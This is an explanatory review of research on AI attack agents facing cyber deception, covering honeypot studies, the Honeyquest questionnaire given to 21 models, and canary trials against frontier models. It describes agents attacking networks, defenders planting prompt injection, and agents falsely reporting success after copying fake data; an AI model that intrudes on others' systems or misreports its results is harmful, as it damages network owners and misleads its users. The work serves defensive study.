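# How reliably AI agents use tools in networks that deceive and detect them

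## What does it mean for a network to resist an automated agent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling software tools in a loop and reading what the tools return. People now use such agents on computer networks, either to test their own defences or to break into other people's systems. *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* (Zeltser, 2026) describes an intrusion campaign, reported by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, in which AI did most of the work and at its peak made thousands of requests, often several a second. Defenders have long used access controls and alarms against human intruders, along with decoys, which are fake machines, accounts and files that exist only to mislead whoever touches them. How well these measures work against an agent depends a good deal on how the agent learns about the network.

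### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software first puts the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt, the text that the model reads. The model then either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times. The run ends when the model writes a message without requesting another tool call.

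The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and limits. It has to manage memory because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a run grows too long, Codex replaces the record so far with a shorter version, and the agent loses any early observations that version leaves out.

Apart from general knowledge from its training and any facts the user supplies about the target, a model relies on tool output. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes tool results as the "ground truth" by which an agent assesses its progress, and recommends agents for "trusted environments". That description is fair on a programmer's own machine, where a failed test means something is wrong with the code or the test. On somebody else's network, the owner decides what a scan returns, what the files contain and which error follows a failed login.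 *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a study of attacking agents and decoys, points out that reconnaissance results go straight back into the model's context, so a decoy becomes part of the evidence the agent uses to choose its next action. The attack software reviewed in the study had no explicit way to check whether a service was genuine.

A defender can also plant instructions alongside false facts. Prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction, and a file on a server can contain such text. A false line keeps doing damage because it stays in the prompt and later steps build on it. Anthropic's guide warns of such compounding errors even where nobody is trying to cause them.

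### Enumeration and what gets in its way

An intruder usually starts without knowing a network's layout, so much of the early work is enumeration, which means systematically listing the network's hosts (machines), services, accounts and files. The intruder uses this list to decide where to go next.

A hypothetical company keeps a text file in a shared folder on its file server. The file lists a dozen account names and passwords, apparently the IT department's, but all of them are fake. An agent trying to reach the customer database lists the folders, finds the file, reads it and tries the first password. The result depends on the kind of resistance the company has built, or has ended up with by accident.

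Suppose first that the company planted the file. This is deception, and the file is a canary, a fake credential, file or address that raises an alert when someone uses it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls it a honeytoken. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) quotes the agency's definition, which requires that the object have "no legitimate business use". No employee needs the file, so any use of it is worth investigating. One of the passwords might also open an account on a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate use. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of honeypot research, classifies honeypots by how much interaction they allow. A low-interaction honeypot is a program that imitates a few responses, which is cheap and safe but not very convincing. A high-interaction honeypot is generally a real computer, which is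 more convincing but costs more to run and gives the intruder more to abuse.

Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using* that CISA's guidance sorts the purposes of decoys under the headings expose, affect and elicit. The password file exposes the intruder. If it also draws the intruder away from a real target, such as the database, that is called misdirection. Watching the intruder inside the honeypot elicits information, but CISA treats this as a later step because it requires isolated machines and skilled staff. The vocabulary is not settled. Bridges and colleagues use "canary" for a whole decoy system meant to reveal a break-in quickly, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* lists inconsistent terminology among the findings of a British government pilot with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers.

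Now suppose the file was left over from a training course rather than planted as a trap. Its passwords never worked, and it has no alarm attached. The company can still notice the agent by its behaviour, which is detection. Endpoint protection, software on each machine that detects or blocks suspicious behaviour, may halt a program that opens several hundred files in a minute. The server's logs record the reads and the failed login, and monitoring software may flag them. If security staff are on duty, one of them can phone the employee whose account the agent is using and then disable the account. Any of these measures can fail. Bridges and colleagues explain that telling an attack from ordinary work in network logs is slow and takes knowledge of the particular network, because the logs are large and varied and single entries reveal little. A decoy eases this problem because contact with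 it is much easier to interpret.

The last kind of resistance is irregularity, meaning nonstandard configurations that break learned routines. Say the company runs a home-made file server. Folders have numbers for names, staff log in through an in-house program, and the leftover passwords are in a format that no current program accepts. An agent whose habits come from ordinary servers gets empty lists and unfamiliar errors. It may conclude that the server is broken or the passwords are out of date, and keep trying variations. Cordeiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents prompted in a common style performed much worse once a task departed from the examples in the prompt. That finding concerns examples in a prompt, not habits from training, so applying it to odd networks is a reasonable guess that needs its own test.

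Hardening means removing weaknesses and restricting access, without deception. A company that deletes the password file and restricts the folder to two people has hardened its server, though the server may still be entirely standard.

### Stopped, delayed, detected or wrong

A success rate is the share of runs in which an agent reached its goal, and it leaves out most of what matters to a defender.

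If the passwords fail and the agent finds no other way forward, the file has stopped it. Or the agent may try every password on every machine it can find, give up on them after an hour and reach the database by another route. The success rate counts this as a win for the agent and leaves out the delay. If the first login raised an alert, the company may have been able to see the agent the whole time, even though it reached the database. Whether that is a good result for the company depends on whether anyone was there to act on the alert.

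The agent may also report a success that never happened. For example, it might log into the honeypot, copy a fake customer database and tell its user that the job is done. This can easily happen because, as Bolin describes the loop, a run ends with a message from the model, and the basic loop has no step that checks the message against the state of the network. Developers can add such checks, and the user may spot the error later, but until then the intruder is worse off than if the agent had reported a failure.

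Several of these outcomes can occur in one run, and defenders will rank them differently. A firm with nobody on duty at night gains little from an alert then and may prefer a trap that wastes the intruder's time, while a firm with a full security team would rather have the alert. Delay uses up a human intruder's hours and patience, but for an agent it mostly adds to the cost of running the model.

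One run is poor evidence for any of this, because a model's output is partly random and the same agent can take different paths through the same network. Reliability means performance over repeated runs, measured as the chance of succeeding at least once or of succeeding every time. If an agent succeeds in a single run with probability p, and the runs are independent, it succeeds at least once in n runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and in all n with probability pⁿ. An agent that succeeds one time in five therefore has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success in ten runs, which is good enough for an intruder who can start again unnoticed. With canaries, however, the agent has to avoid every one. The fell-for-trap rate is the share of encounters with bait in which the attacker acts on it. At a rate of only 10 per cent, an agent that meets twelve canaries has a 28 per cent chance of getting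 past them all.

Real runs are not independent. A model that misreads one kind of file tends to misread it every time, and a defender who noticed the first attempt may have changed the network before the second. This is a reason to vary the setting as well as repeat the tests. Cordeiro and colleagues, for example, ran three models against eleven network set-ups over twelve cycles and collected 1,544 attack reports.

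### Deception against people

Honeypots date back to at least the 1980s, and commercial interest in deception has come and gone in waves since. Zeltser, who has watched several of these waves, writes that security teams treated decoys as optional and as one more thing to maintain. Larger companies bought four of the five leading suppliers on a 2021 list in 2021 and 2022. Interest has since returned, partly because AI speeds up attacks and partly because of an old argument that intruders know the network less well than its owner does, so they are the ones likely to touch a decoy. CISA published its first guidance on decoys in September 2026.

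Controlled evidence that decoys work on skilled people is more recent than the decoys themselves, and much of it comes from one research programme. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes how the programme began. A red team of three, specialists who attack networks with the owner's permission, attacked a live research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, the team did not know that the network contained decoys, which made up 19 per cent of the machines and drew 83 per cent of the attacks. The second time, the researchers disclosed the decoys, and the team grew more cautious but could not pick them out. Before the third, the researchers announced decoys but removed them all. The team spent much of its time hunting for them, confidently labelled some real machines as fake, and never worked out that there were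 no decoys. The team avoided detection only the fourth time, when it had the decoy system's user guide, and it had to use slower methods to do so. The study cannot settle much, because it had no comparison group and only three participants, who learned as they went, but the third round suggested that a warning might work even without any decoys.

In *The Tularosa study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues tested this in what they called the largest study of its kind on professional red-teamers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results from 123 of the 139 participants. Each participant worked alone for a day on a separate copy of a cyber range, a simulated network built for exercises and tests, with 50 real machines. For two of the four groups, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered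 scans almost as real machines did but on which every attack failed. The researchers warned one group with decoys and one without that there might be deception on the network.

| Group | Detected attempts on real machines with one well-known exploit (mean) | Successful exploits reported (mean) | Minutes to first decoy alert (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 3.87 | 8.4 | – |
| No decoys, warning | 3.82 | 4.8 | – |
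| Decoys, no warning | 2.90 | 2.3 | 20.6 |
| Decoys and warning | 0.87 | 1.9 | 11.7 |

Decoys hindered participants, and did so most when participants were warned about them, even though deception is commonly thought to work only if it stays secret. Warned participants set off the first alert sooner, apparently because they went looking for the trick. One wrote afterwards, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

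In the 2021 analysis of Tularosa, the warning had no statistically significant effect on any measure when there were no decoys, though later accounts, including Cordeiro and colleagues' summary, sometimes credit the warning alone with slowing attackers. Without decoys, warned and unwarned participants used the well-known exploit about equally. Warned participants as a whole took longer to choose their first real target, 175 minutes against 129, but that difference was not significant either. The remaining evidence that the warning alone had an effect is a handful of remarks, such as one participant's complaint about a network "filled with deception" when it contained none. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that their simulated network had too few of the natural oddities that a nervous intruder on a live network could mistake for a trap. That is possible and would fit the pilot, but they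 have yet to show it.

The study also reports detection and participants' perceptions separately from their success. Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. The group with decoys and a warning made the least progress, yet 24 per cent of its members focused mainly on failure in their closing reports, compared with 27 per cent in the group that faced no deception. The laboratory had no live defenders and no penalty for getting caught, and participants worked for a single day, while more than half of these professionals usually take a week or longer. In Moonraker, another controlled experiment, deception on individual machines also meant that fewer participants finished the task, and those who did took longer.

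### Skill and judgement

When attacks on decoys failed in the first round of the pilot, the red team blamed their typing or their tools and did not think to question whether the machines were real. They were already experts, so more technical skill would hardly have helped them.

Their mistake illustrates the difference between capability and contextual judgement, both of which an intruder needs. Capability is the ability to carry out a technical step once the situation is correctly understood. Contextual judgement is the ability to recognise from evidence what kind of environment one is in and to adjust one's actions accordingly. Opening the password file and logging in with its contents takes capability, while asking why the file is there, and holding off if there is no good answer, takes judgement. A model can manage one part of judgement, recognition or action, without the other. Researchers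 measure this as the recognition-action gap, the difference between how often a model identifies a trap and how often it avoids it.

One hypothesis is that agents fail because of poor judgement rather than a lack of technical skill. They misread where they are or do not act on what they have read. Cordeiro and colleagues summarise a version of this as "Framing, not evidence", after comparing agents that differed only in their prompts. Signs of deception appeared about equally often in both groups, but the agents whose prompt explained those signs identified 97 per cent of honeypots, while the others identified 19 per cent. However, the longer prompt supplied specialist knowledge, so the agents without it may have lacked knowledge rather than judgement.

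The rival explanation is that the technical work is too hard for agents, so they would fail even without decoys or alarms. If poor judgement is the cause, a better description of the network should help an agent even if its skills haven't improved, and a more skilled model with the same judgement should still fall for the decoys. An agent that fails for lack of skill should instead do about as badly on an equally difficult network, technically, that has no traps. Failures on irregular networks are harder to interpret, because an agent that stalls on the home-made file server may have misunderstood what it was looking at or may not know how to operate it. Tularosa shows one way to distinguish such causes, which is to keep the real machines the same for everyone and vary the decoys and the warning separately.

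## Do AI agents take bait that human attackers recognise?

Tularosa needed a purpose-built network and a day of each professional's time. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) needed far fewer resources. It showed people short pieces of text like those an intruder sees while exploring a system, and asked what they would attack. In *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3 put the same questions to 21 language models. The models took the bait about twice as often as the people had, often after remarking that there might be a trap.

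### How the questionnaire works

Each question is a block of plain text, which may be a folder listing, a web server's settings file (an .htaccess file), the header lines a web server sends with a page (an HTTP response), or a log of the requests a web page makes (HTTP requests). The respondent can put an exploit mark on any line they would examine or attack, put a trap mark on any line they would keep away from, or leave the text unmarked.

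Of the 174 questions, 80 are neutral, most of them taken from real systems and websites. Another 23 contain a real weakness, such as an outdated program. The remaining 71 contain planted bait, such as a file that seems to hold keys. Kahlhofer and colleagues made the bait with 25 deception techniques, usually by adding a line to an existing text, so some questions contain both bait and a real weakness. A respondent counts as falling for a trap if they mark any bait line as one to exploit, however many other lines they mark.

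The researchers recruited volunteers through chat channels for security professionals and for a local hacking-competition team. Seventy-seven started, and the researchers kept the 47 who finished eight tutorial questions. Thirty-five of these were security professionals, most of whom build security products for companies, and 12 were competition players, mostly graduate students. They all knew that some questions contained deception. They could stop whenever they liked, and half answered fewer than 60 questions. The median answer took 19 seconds.

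People marked the bait as something to exploit in 37 per cent of their answers and as a trap in only 15 per cent. In about half, they gave it neither mark. For two of the subtler kinds of bait, they marked it as exploitable in at most 14 per cent of answers and as a trap in at most 3 per cent, so they mostly passed over it. When people avoided a trap, they usually did so by ignoring the line or not noticing it, and a live intruder who overlooks a canary avoids it in the same way.

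### What the models did

Horizon3's white paper on the study, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), gives a total of 10,962 answers, which works out at three per model per question. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) explains in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that every model received the same fixed prompt and replied once, in a set format, without tools or memory. Prinos and colleagues chose this design to separate a model's judgement of what it reads from planning and tool use. This means they tested models rather than agents, because what a model marked had no consequences that it could then read.

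The models' fell-for-trap rate was 78.5 per cent overall, and it was well above the human rate for every type of text.

| Type of text | Models took the bait | People took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| File listings | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings | 87% | 54% |
| HTTP responses | 84% | 36% |
| HTTP requests | 70% | 30% |
| All | 78.5% | 37% |

All 21 models were above the human average, and the lowest rate was 61 per cent.

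| Developer | Share of bait taken, by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 92%; Claude Haiku 4.5, 92%; Claude Opus 4.6, 92%; Claude Opus 4.7, 77%; Claude Opus 4.8, 73% |
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B, 87%; GPT-5.4, 82%; GPT-OSS 120B, 79%; GPT-5.5, 72% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Coder 480B, 82%; Qwen3-32B, 77%; Qwen3-235B, 66% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, 92%; Kimi K2 Thinking, 61% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1, 84%; DeepSeek V3.2, 73% |
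| Mistral | Devstral 2, 86% |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Super, 82% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 68% |
| Security specialists | WhiteRabbitNeo 2, 72%; Foundation-Sec 8B, 63% |

Horizon3 concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting traps. The table as a whole fairly supports this, since the weakest models did not take the most bait and several small ones did better than the flagship models. The conclusion is less convincing within a single series. Claude Opus's rate of taking bait fell from 92 per cent to 77 and then 73 over three successive versions, and GPT-5.5 took less bait than GPT-5.4. With 71 bait questions, the last drop in the Opus series amounts to about three questions and could easily be chance, but the drop across all three versions is more than a dozen questions. Kimi's rate rose from 61 per cent for K2 Thinking to 92 for the later K2.5. Newer models do not reliably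 improve, but some do, so 78.5 per cent may overstate how readily a model released since the study would take the same bait.

### How much is just more marking?

The models also marked more of the real weaknesses than people did, 77.6 per cent against 44 per cent. Horizon3 treats this as a second finding, that AI attackers are more capable as well as easier to deceive. But both results may well have the same cause, because a respondent who puts exploit marks on more lines will mark more of the real weaknesses and more of the bait.

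If one line in a ten-line file listing is bait, someone who marks two lines at random hits it 20 per cent of the time and someone who marks five hits it half the time, even though both are equally gullible. Kahlhofer and colleagues knew about this weakness in their scoring rule and checked that it did little harm with people, who placed an average of 1.8 marks per answer and marked every line in only 0.19 per cent of answers. The rule needs the same check with models, but the white paper gives neither their average number of marks nor how often they marked something to attack in a neutral text. People did the latter in 44 per cent of their answers to neutral questions, so they were not very cautious.

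Comparing how often respondents marked bait and real weaknesses is a better measure of judgement than the bait figures alone, because it is less affected by a habit of marking many lines, which raises both rates. People marked 44 per cent of real weaknesses and 37 per cent of bait, a small difference but too large to put down to chance. Models marked 77.6 per cent of real weaknesses and 78.5 per cent of bait, so they did not distinguish between the two. This suggests that models were somewhat worse than people at telling bait from real weaknesses, but by a much smaller margin than the bait figures alone would imply.

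Kahlhofer and colleagues point out, however, that a single piece of text often does not show whether a weakness is planted or genuine, so they did not score people on whether they identified a question's type. Because good bait copies real weaknesses, a model that marks a convincing copy has made a reasonable guess from the text it was given. On a real network, an agent could look further before deciding.

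Obvious bait is a better test of judgement, and the models look worse on it. Human participants took a file named as a list of passwords in 46 per cent of answers and marked it as a trap in 49 per cent. Horizon3 reports that models took obvious credential and key bait 83 to 100 per cent of the time. The white paper compares this with people who "recognize the same bait 46–66% of the time", but this seems to be a slip, since in the original results people *took* such bait 46 to 66 per cent of the time. The models still took the bait more often than people did, but people recognised it much less reliably than the white paper implies.

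### The recognition-action gap

When a model named a trap in its reasoning before placing its marks, it still took the bait 73.4 per cent of the time and avoided it 20 per cent of the time. This result, which Horizon3 calls the recognition-action gap, has drawn the most attention.

Claude Opus 4.8 named a trap in 98 per cent of its reasoning but still took 73 per cent of the bait, so nearly all its mistakes came after some mention of a trap. Llama 4 Maverick named a trap in only 10 per cent and took 68 per cent of the bait. It therefore left 32 per cent alone while rarely suspecting anything, much as people did with the lines they passed over. The white paper's chart calculates the gap between recognition and action by subtracting how often a model took the bait from how often it named a trap, which gives 25 percentage points for Claude and minus 58 for Llama. This is an awkward measure of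 judgement, because a model that named every trap and took all the bait would have a gap of zero. Subtracting how often each model left the bait alone from how often it named a trap gives at least 71 points for Claude and about minus 22 for Llama. Llama's figure is negative because the questionnaire counts an overlooked trap as an avoided one.

Across the whole group, models that named traps more often were not noticeably better at avoiding them. Prinos and colleagues ranked the models by how often they named traps and by how often they took them, and found a rank correlation of 0.08 (p = 0.73), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The p-value is what 21 data points would give, one for each model. This comparison between models cannot show whether noticing a particular trap changes what a model does about it, although the white paper concludes roughly that it doesn't. Even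 between models, there could be a moderate relationship in either direction, because with 21 points the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.5.

A direct test of whether noticing a trap helps would compare the same model on the same kind of bait when it names the trap and when it doesn't. The nearest available comparison is between the 73.4 per cent after a trap was named and the 78.5 per cent overall. The difference may reflect a small benefit, but the figures pool models that behave very differently.

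What counted as naming a trap also affects the size of the gap. The white paper prints four examples, and only one is a clear case, in which a model calls a password file an obvious honeypot and marks it for attack anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 marks a planted line after writing that nothing in the text is "shaped like deliberate bait", which is an ordinary failure to recognise a trap. Kimi K2.5 correctly picks out two decoy lines and then marks a third planted line that it takes to be real. Claude Opus 4.7 marks a very old version of a web server while wondering whether it is a honeypot, but Kahlhofer and colleagues' own list classes that line as a real weakness, so marking it was correct. (The model may have marked bait elsewhere in the same text.)

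The 73.4 per cent figure overstates how often models knowingly act on bait if many of the counted cases resemble Kimi's, where the model suspected one line and attacked another. False alarms could also inflate it, because the task asks for traps and a model may mention them in almost every answer, whether or not there are any. People marked traps in 9 per cent of neutral texts. There is no similar figure for Claude Opus 4.8, so its 98 per cent could reflect either skill at spotting traps or a habit of mentioning honeypots, and warning about every line would not help it choose between them.

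The questionnaire can't show whether people also act on bait they suspect, because it recorded their marks and not their thoughts. A trap mark meant by definition that the person would stay away. Someone who thought "probably a honeypot, but worth a look" would have placed an exploit mark, and the researchers would have counted them as an unsuspecting victim. Tularosa's warned participants also knew that there might be decoys and attacked them anyway. Acting on suspected bait may even be sensible for an attacker who loses nothing by setting off an alarm. There is therefore good evidence that models act on bait they suspect, but it has not been shown that they differ from people in this.

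### Do decoys still divert attention?

Kahlhofer and colleagues also tested misdirection by showing the same participants a text with a real weakness and a second version with bait added. Over 216 pairs, people marked the weakness 87 times without bait and 68 times with it, a relative drop of 22 per cent. The drop is statistically significant, but the test covered only five deception techniques. Two of them, both planted header lines, account for 15 of the 19 lost marks, and the other three showed no significant effect.

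The models marked the real weakness slightly more often when there was bait beside it (+9.9 per cent), but the change was not significant. Horizon3 says this is because an AI attacker works in parallel and "simply grabs the bait and the real risk". It advises companies to stop relying on misdirection and use decoys for detection.

The measurement is plausible, but the advice goes well beyond it. In the questionnaire, a model reads a short text in full and can mark any number of lines, so marking bait doesn't stop it from marking the rest. An agent on a network uses up tool calls, time and context on whatever it pursues. In live runs reported in *Perry* (2025), an older Claude model directed about 90 per cent of its commands at decoys. An attacker who runs many agents at once might well cover both the bait and the real target, but a questionnaire with unlimited marks is the wrong way to test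 that.

### From the questionnaire to a network

Some of Kahlhofer and colleagues' results match behaviour outside the questionnaire. An earlier study had left files on public file-sharing services and recorded which ones attackers tried to download. Three of the file names also appeared in Honeyquest and ranked in the same order of attractiveness, though their levels of attractiveness were quite different.

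| File, by apparent content | Download attempts on real services | Exploit marks in Honeyquest |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card details | 22% | 51% |
| Customer list | 9% | 43% |
| Spam list | 5% | 17% |

The questionnaire ranked the three files correctly, but its rates were two to five times as high as the real ones. The comparison covers only three files, and the real attackers may have had different aims. Still, marking a file is easier than downloading it, which would probably inflate the rates. Some participants said it was better to mark too much than too little, and others felt an urge to get the answers right. A model that has learned to give full answers may also mark too much in this format, which is another reason to trust the questionnaire's rankings of bait more than its percentages.

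The human baseline is also weaker than the white paper suggests. Horizon3 describes the 47 people as red-teamers, although most build security products or compete in hacking games. The white paper states that every model fell for traps more often than "the best human attackers", but the comparison is with an average, which the web page for *Hacking the Hackers* more accurately calls the human baseline. The people answered an average of 76 questions each, while the models answered all 174. These differences probably do not explain the gap of 41 percentage points, but they make "2.1 times as susceptible" a poor guide to how an agent would compare with a professional intruder.

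Horizon3 has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells automated security testing and decoys that raise alerts, and the slips in its white paper all make the contrast between models and people look greater than it was. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Snehal Antani, suggested at a briefing that good deception and a quick response could render AI attackers "completely obsolete". Antani also conceded that a capable attacker might still recognise the deception, and advised companies to keep patching and restricting access. He thinks models take the bait because they learned from public security data and look for things they remember from it, such as files of login details. That is a reasonable guess, but the questionnaire does not test it. Kahlhofer and colleagues have published their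 questions and raw data, so researchers without a commercial interest can repeat the comparison.

Live tests have already produced results that the questionnaire would not have predicted. In the *Optional Traps* (2026) trial, an agent ignored every decoy it did not need. According to hrbrmstr, Prinos and colleagues note that their results conflict with those of the security company Tracebit, which repeated Tularosa with AI attackers and found that merely warning them about decoys sharply cut their success. The questionnaire in effect warns every model by asking it to look for traps, yet the models still took the bait. The network, the prompt or the type of decoy could explain the difference. Cordeiro and colleagues' adaptation of Honeyquest would help to separate these causes, because two of its six questions give an agent the same network scan and differ only in whether they warn of deception.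 There is no agreed way to settle such conflicts yet, and *Beyond Guesswork* (Kahlhofer and Krieger, 2026) describes the basic methods for measuring deception as underdeveloped.

The claim that carries over best is that a model can be aware of traps and still act on one. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, saw something similar when they tested ARTEX, an AI attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, on vulnerable web applications defended with decoys. ARTEX had instructions to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, but in 30 of 120 attacks it reported a planted fake secret as genuine. In 20 of those 30, it had not found any working way in. In five of the 30, it had labelled another item a decoy in the same report. Reporting a false secret is a different mistake from setting off an alarm, and five cases are few, but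 they closely resemble Kimi's answer in the questionnaire, in which the model caught two decoys and trusted the third.

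## Do ordinary traps stop an agent or only reveal it?

Language models took 78.5 per cent of the bait in the questionnaire, so an agent on a live network should set off canaries often. But an alert does not keep the agent out, and a trial can show whether bait also stops agents only if some runs have the same hardening and no bait. Raditio Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, found few earlier studies with such a comparison and built one for *Optional Traps*. *Optional Traps* reports four small studies of a mock records service that gives invented records to anyone who presents a valid key.

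### Decoys beside the path

In the first study, the service had a real weakness, a debugging page that disclosed the working key. Ghifiardi put decoys elsewhere on the service. One arrangement had a fake internal interface and a fake backup file containing a canary key. In the other, the fake interface also returned endless pages to keep an agent busy. The agent used a small model with 9.7 billion parameters, run on a local computer.

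With either set of decoys in place, the agent read the real key and exported the records in six calls, which took about a minute. It never requested a decoy. In the session without decoys, it found the key but kept sending it to the wrong address until its three minutes ran out. Ghifiardi ran only one session per arrangement, so this difference is weak evidence that the decoys helped the attacker. The two sessions with decoys are probably the same run recorded twice, since they have the same random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices), the same number of calls and exactly the same amount of text.

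The single remaining counter-example has a plain explanation. The agent needed a key, found one on the debugging page, and had no reason to look further. Similarly, a fake password file doesn't help a company if the agent finds the real database password in the first folder it opens. Ghifiardi concludes that defenders must place bait where the agent has to look. Roh and colleagues make a similar point about AgentTrap, which places decoys beside a vulnerable part of a website but leaves that part reachable. AgentTrap reduced attack success only from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent, and this arrangement protects the real target only while the agent prefers the bait.

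### What hardening does on its own

For the second study Ghifiardi put a gateway, a program that checks every request, in front of the service and changed what the debugging page returned. Sixty sessions with a model of 4 billion parameters gave these results:

| Version | Debugging page returned | Agent exported the records | Gateway cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
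| Hardened | "Not found" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened, with canary | A canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Each of the 20 sets had three sessions, one for each version, that used the same task and random seed. Ghifiardi fixed the protocol before the first measured run but did not register it externally.

The middle row makes the study useful because it shows that removing the real key prevented the exports. The hardened version without a canary prevented as many exports as the version with one, and no pair of sessions differed between the two. Without that row, most readers would have credited the canary, since exports fell from 20 to none once it was in place. The McNemar test, which counts only the pairs in which two versions gave different results, puts the probability of so lopsided a split by chance at 2 × 0.5²⁰, or about two in a million. Because the canary key took the place of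 the real key, a trial without the middle row could not have separated the effect of adding one from the effect of removing the other. Any trial that swaps a weakness for bait will have this problem unless it also tests the removal alone.

A canary might still prevent some attacks, despite this result. The mock service had only one weakness, so once it was closed the agent had no way in and a canary could not reduce its successes further. Testing prevention would have required a fourth version, with the real leak left open and a canary with automatic blocking beside it. Only the first study tested something similar, in what amounts to one run. Owners of real networks seldom know all their weaknesses, and cutting an agent off at its first mistake might keep it from exploiting one they have missed.

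An agent that failed all 20 runs could still have succeeded in further runs. For both hardened versions, the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard range of true rates compatible with a count, runs from 0 to 16.1 per cent. With no successes in n runs, its upper end is z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.96, which gives 3.84 / 23.84 here. An agent with a true success rate of 16.1 per cent would fail 20 times in a row about 3 per cent of the time. Ghifiardi would have needed about 380 runs without an export to bring the upper end down to 1 per cent.

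The same method gives a range of 76 to 99 per cent for the 19 detections. In the one session without a detection, the agent escaped notice because it made a mistake. It read the bait but presented a key that the gateway did not recognise, then spent its remaining turns on a page that did not exist. The instructions told the agent which pages to look at and where to export the records, so it did not have to find the bait. The 19 detections therefore measure how readily an agent uses a planted key once someone has pointed it to the right place, and are weak evidence of how often it would find the key on its own.

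### From an alert to a block

A canary can still prevent harm if the alert leads to a block before the agent reaches its goal. The third study measured how quickly that could happen. Ghifiardi connected the gateway to OpenCanary, a free honeypot program from the security company Thinkst, on a machine in Google's cloud. The attacker was a script with no language model, and Ghifiardi gave it a valid key so that only detection could stop it.

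The script logged in to the honeypot, the honeypot raised an alert, and the gateway refused the script's next export within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. That figure is an upper bound for one run, because it includes the time to send and check requests. An earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds. Another client completed 100 out of 100 requests after the block, so the gateway had cut off only the attacker. The gateway also rejected forged and repeated alerts, which an intruder could otherwise use to lock out legitimate users.

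Roh and colleagues tested automatic response at a larger scale and left the site's real weaknesses unpatched. Their router moved a visitor to an isolated copy of the website if the visitor touched a decoy, used a fake credential or attacked a part of the site that the defenders had predicted to be weak. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real site in 26 of 40 tasks without this defence and in 5 of 40 with it. This is close to the test that Ghifiardi did not run, and it suggests that traps can prevent many compromises when a system responds to them immediately. The decoys alone cannot explain the reduction, because the router also reacted to attack traffic that did not involve bait. The defence also did not make the attacks themselves fail. When Roh and colleagues repeated the test with ARTEX, its exploit worked on the isolated copy in about half of the defended runs.

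### Canary trials on frontier models

Tests of small local models attacking one mock service are a narrow basis for advice to companies. The trials of canaries on frontier models, the most capable available, come from companies that sell canaries. Tracebit, which has published the most, describes AI attackers as "an existential threat to a company like Tracebit", so it has a strong interest in finding that its product still works.

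In its first trial, Tracebit gave ten frontier models limited access to an account on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and let them attack it in 951 runs. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports that the agents took 14 minutes on average to gain full administrator rights. In 95.9 per cent of the runs that led to a compromise, a canary alert came first, with a median of eight minutes' warning before the agent's first critical action. Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, calls that head start "uncomfortably short" for security staff, who must work out what is happening before they can shut the agent out. A company that relies on a person to read the alert would often be too late, but an automatic block like Ghifiardi's, which takes 303 milliseconds, would have ample time.

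Detection did not hold these agents back. For Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), seven models attacked an AWS account that already contained standard canaries, and in 70 of 71 runs the agent still reached at least one objective, such as protected data or higher privileges. Nobody acted on the alerts, so the agents had up to two hours to continue. (The figure fell to 13 of 70 when Tracebit added nine traps designed to waste an agent's effort.)

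That trial had no runs without canaries. The closest comparison comes from Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, in which six models attacked the company's AWS range through a variant of ARTEX. With no canaries or other traps in place, the agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs (97 per cent), compared with 99 per cent in the trial with canaries. These rates give no sign that canaries alone stopped any agent, which agrees with Ghifiardi's result. However, the two trials used different harnesses, and both rates are so close to 100 per cent that a small preventive effect would be hard to see.

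Tracebit then repeated the ARTEX test with the nine added traps. The agents touched a canary in all 59 runs, usually within minutes.

| Model in ARTEX | Median time to first canary touch | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective, in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
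| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | – |

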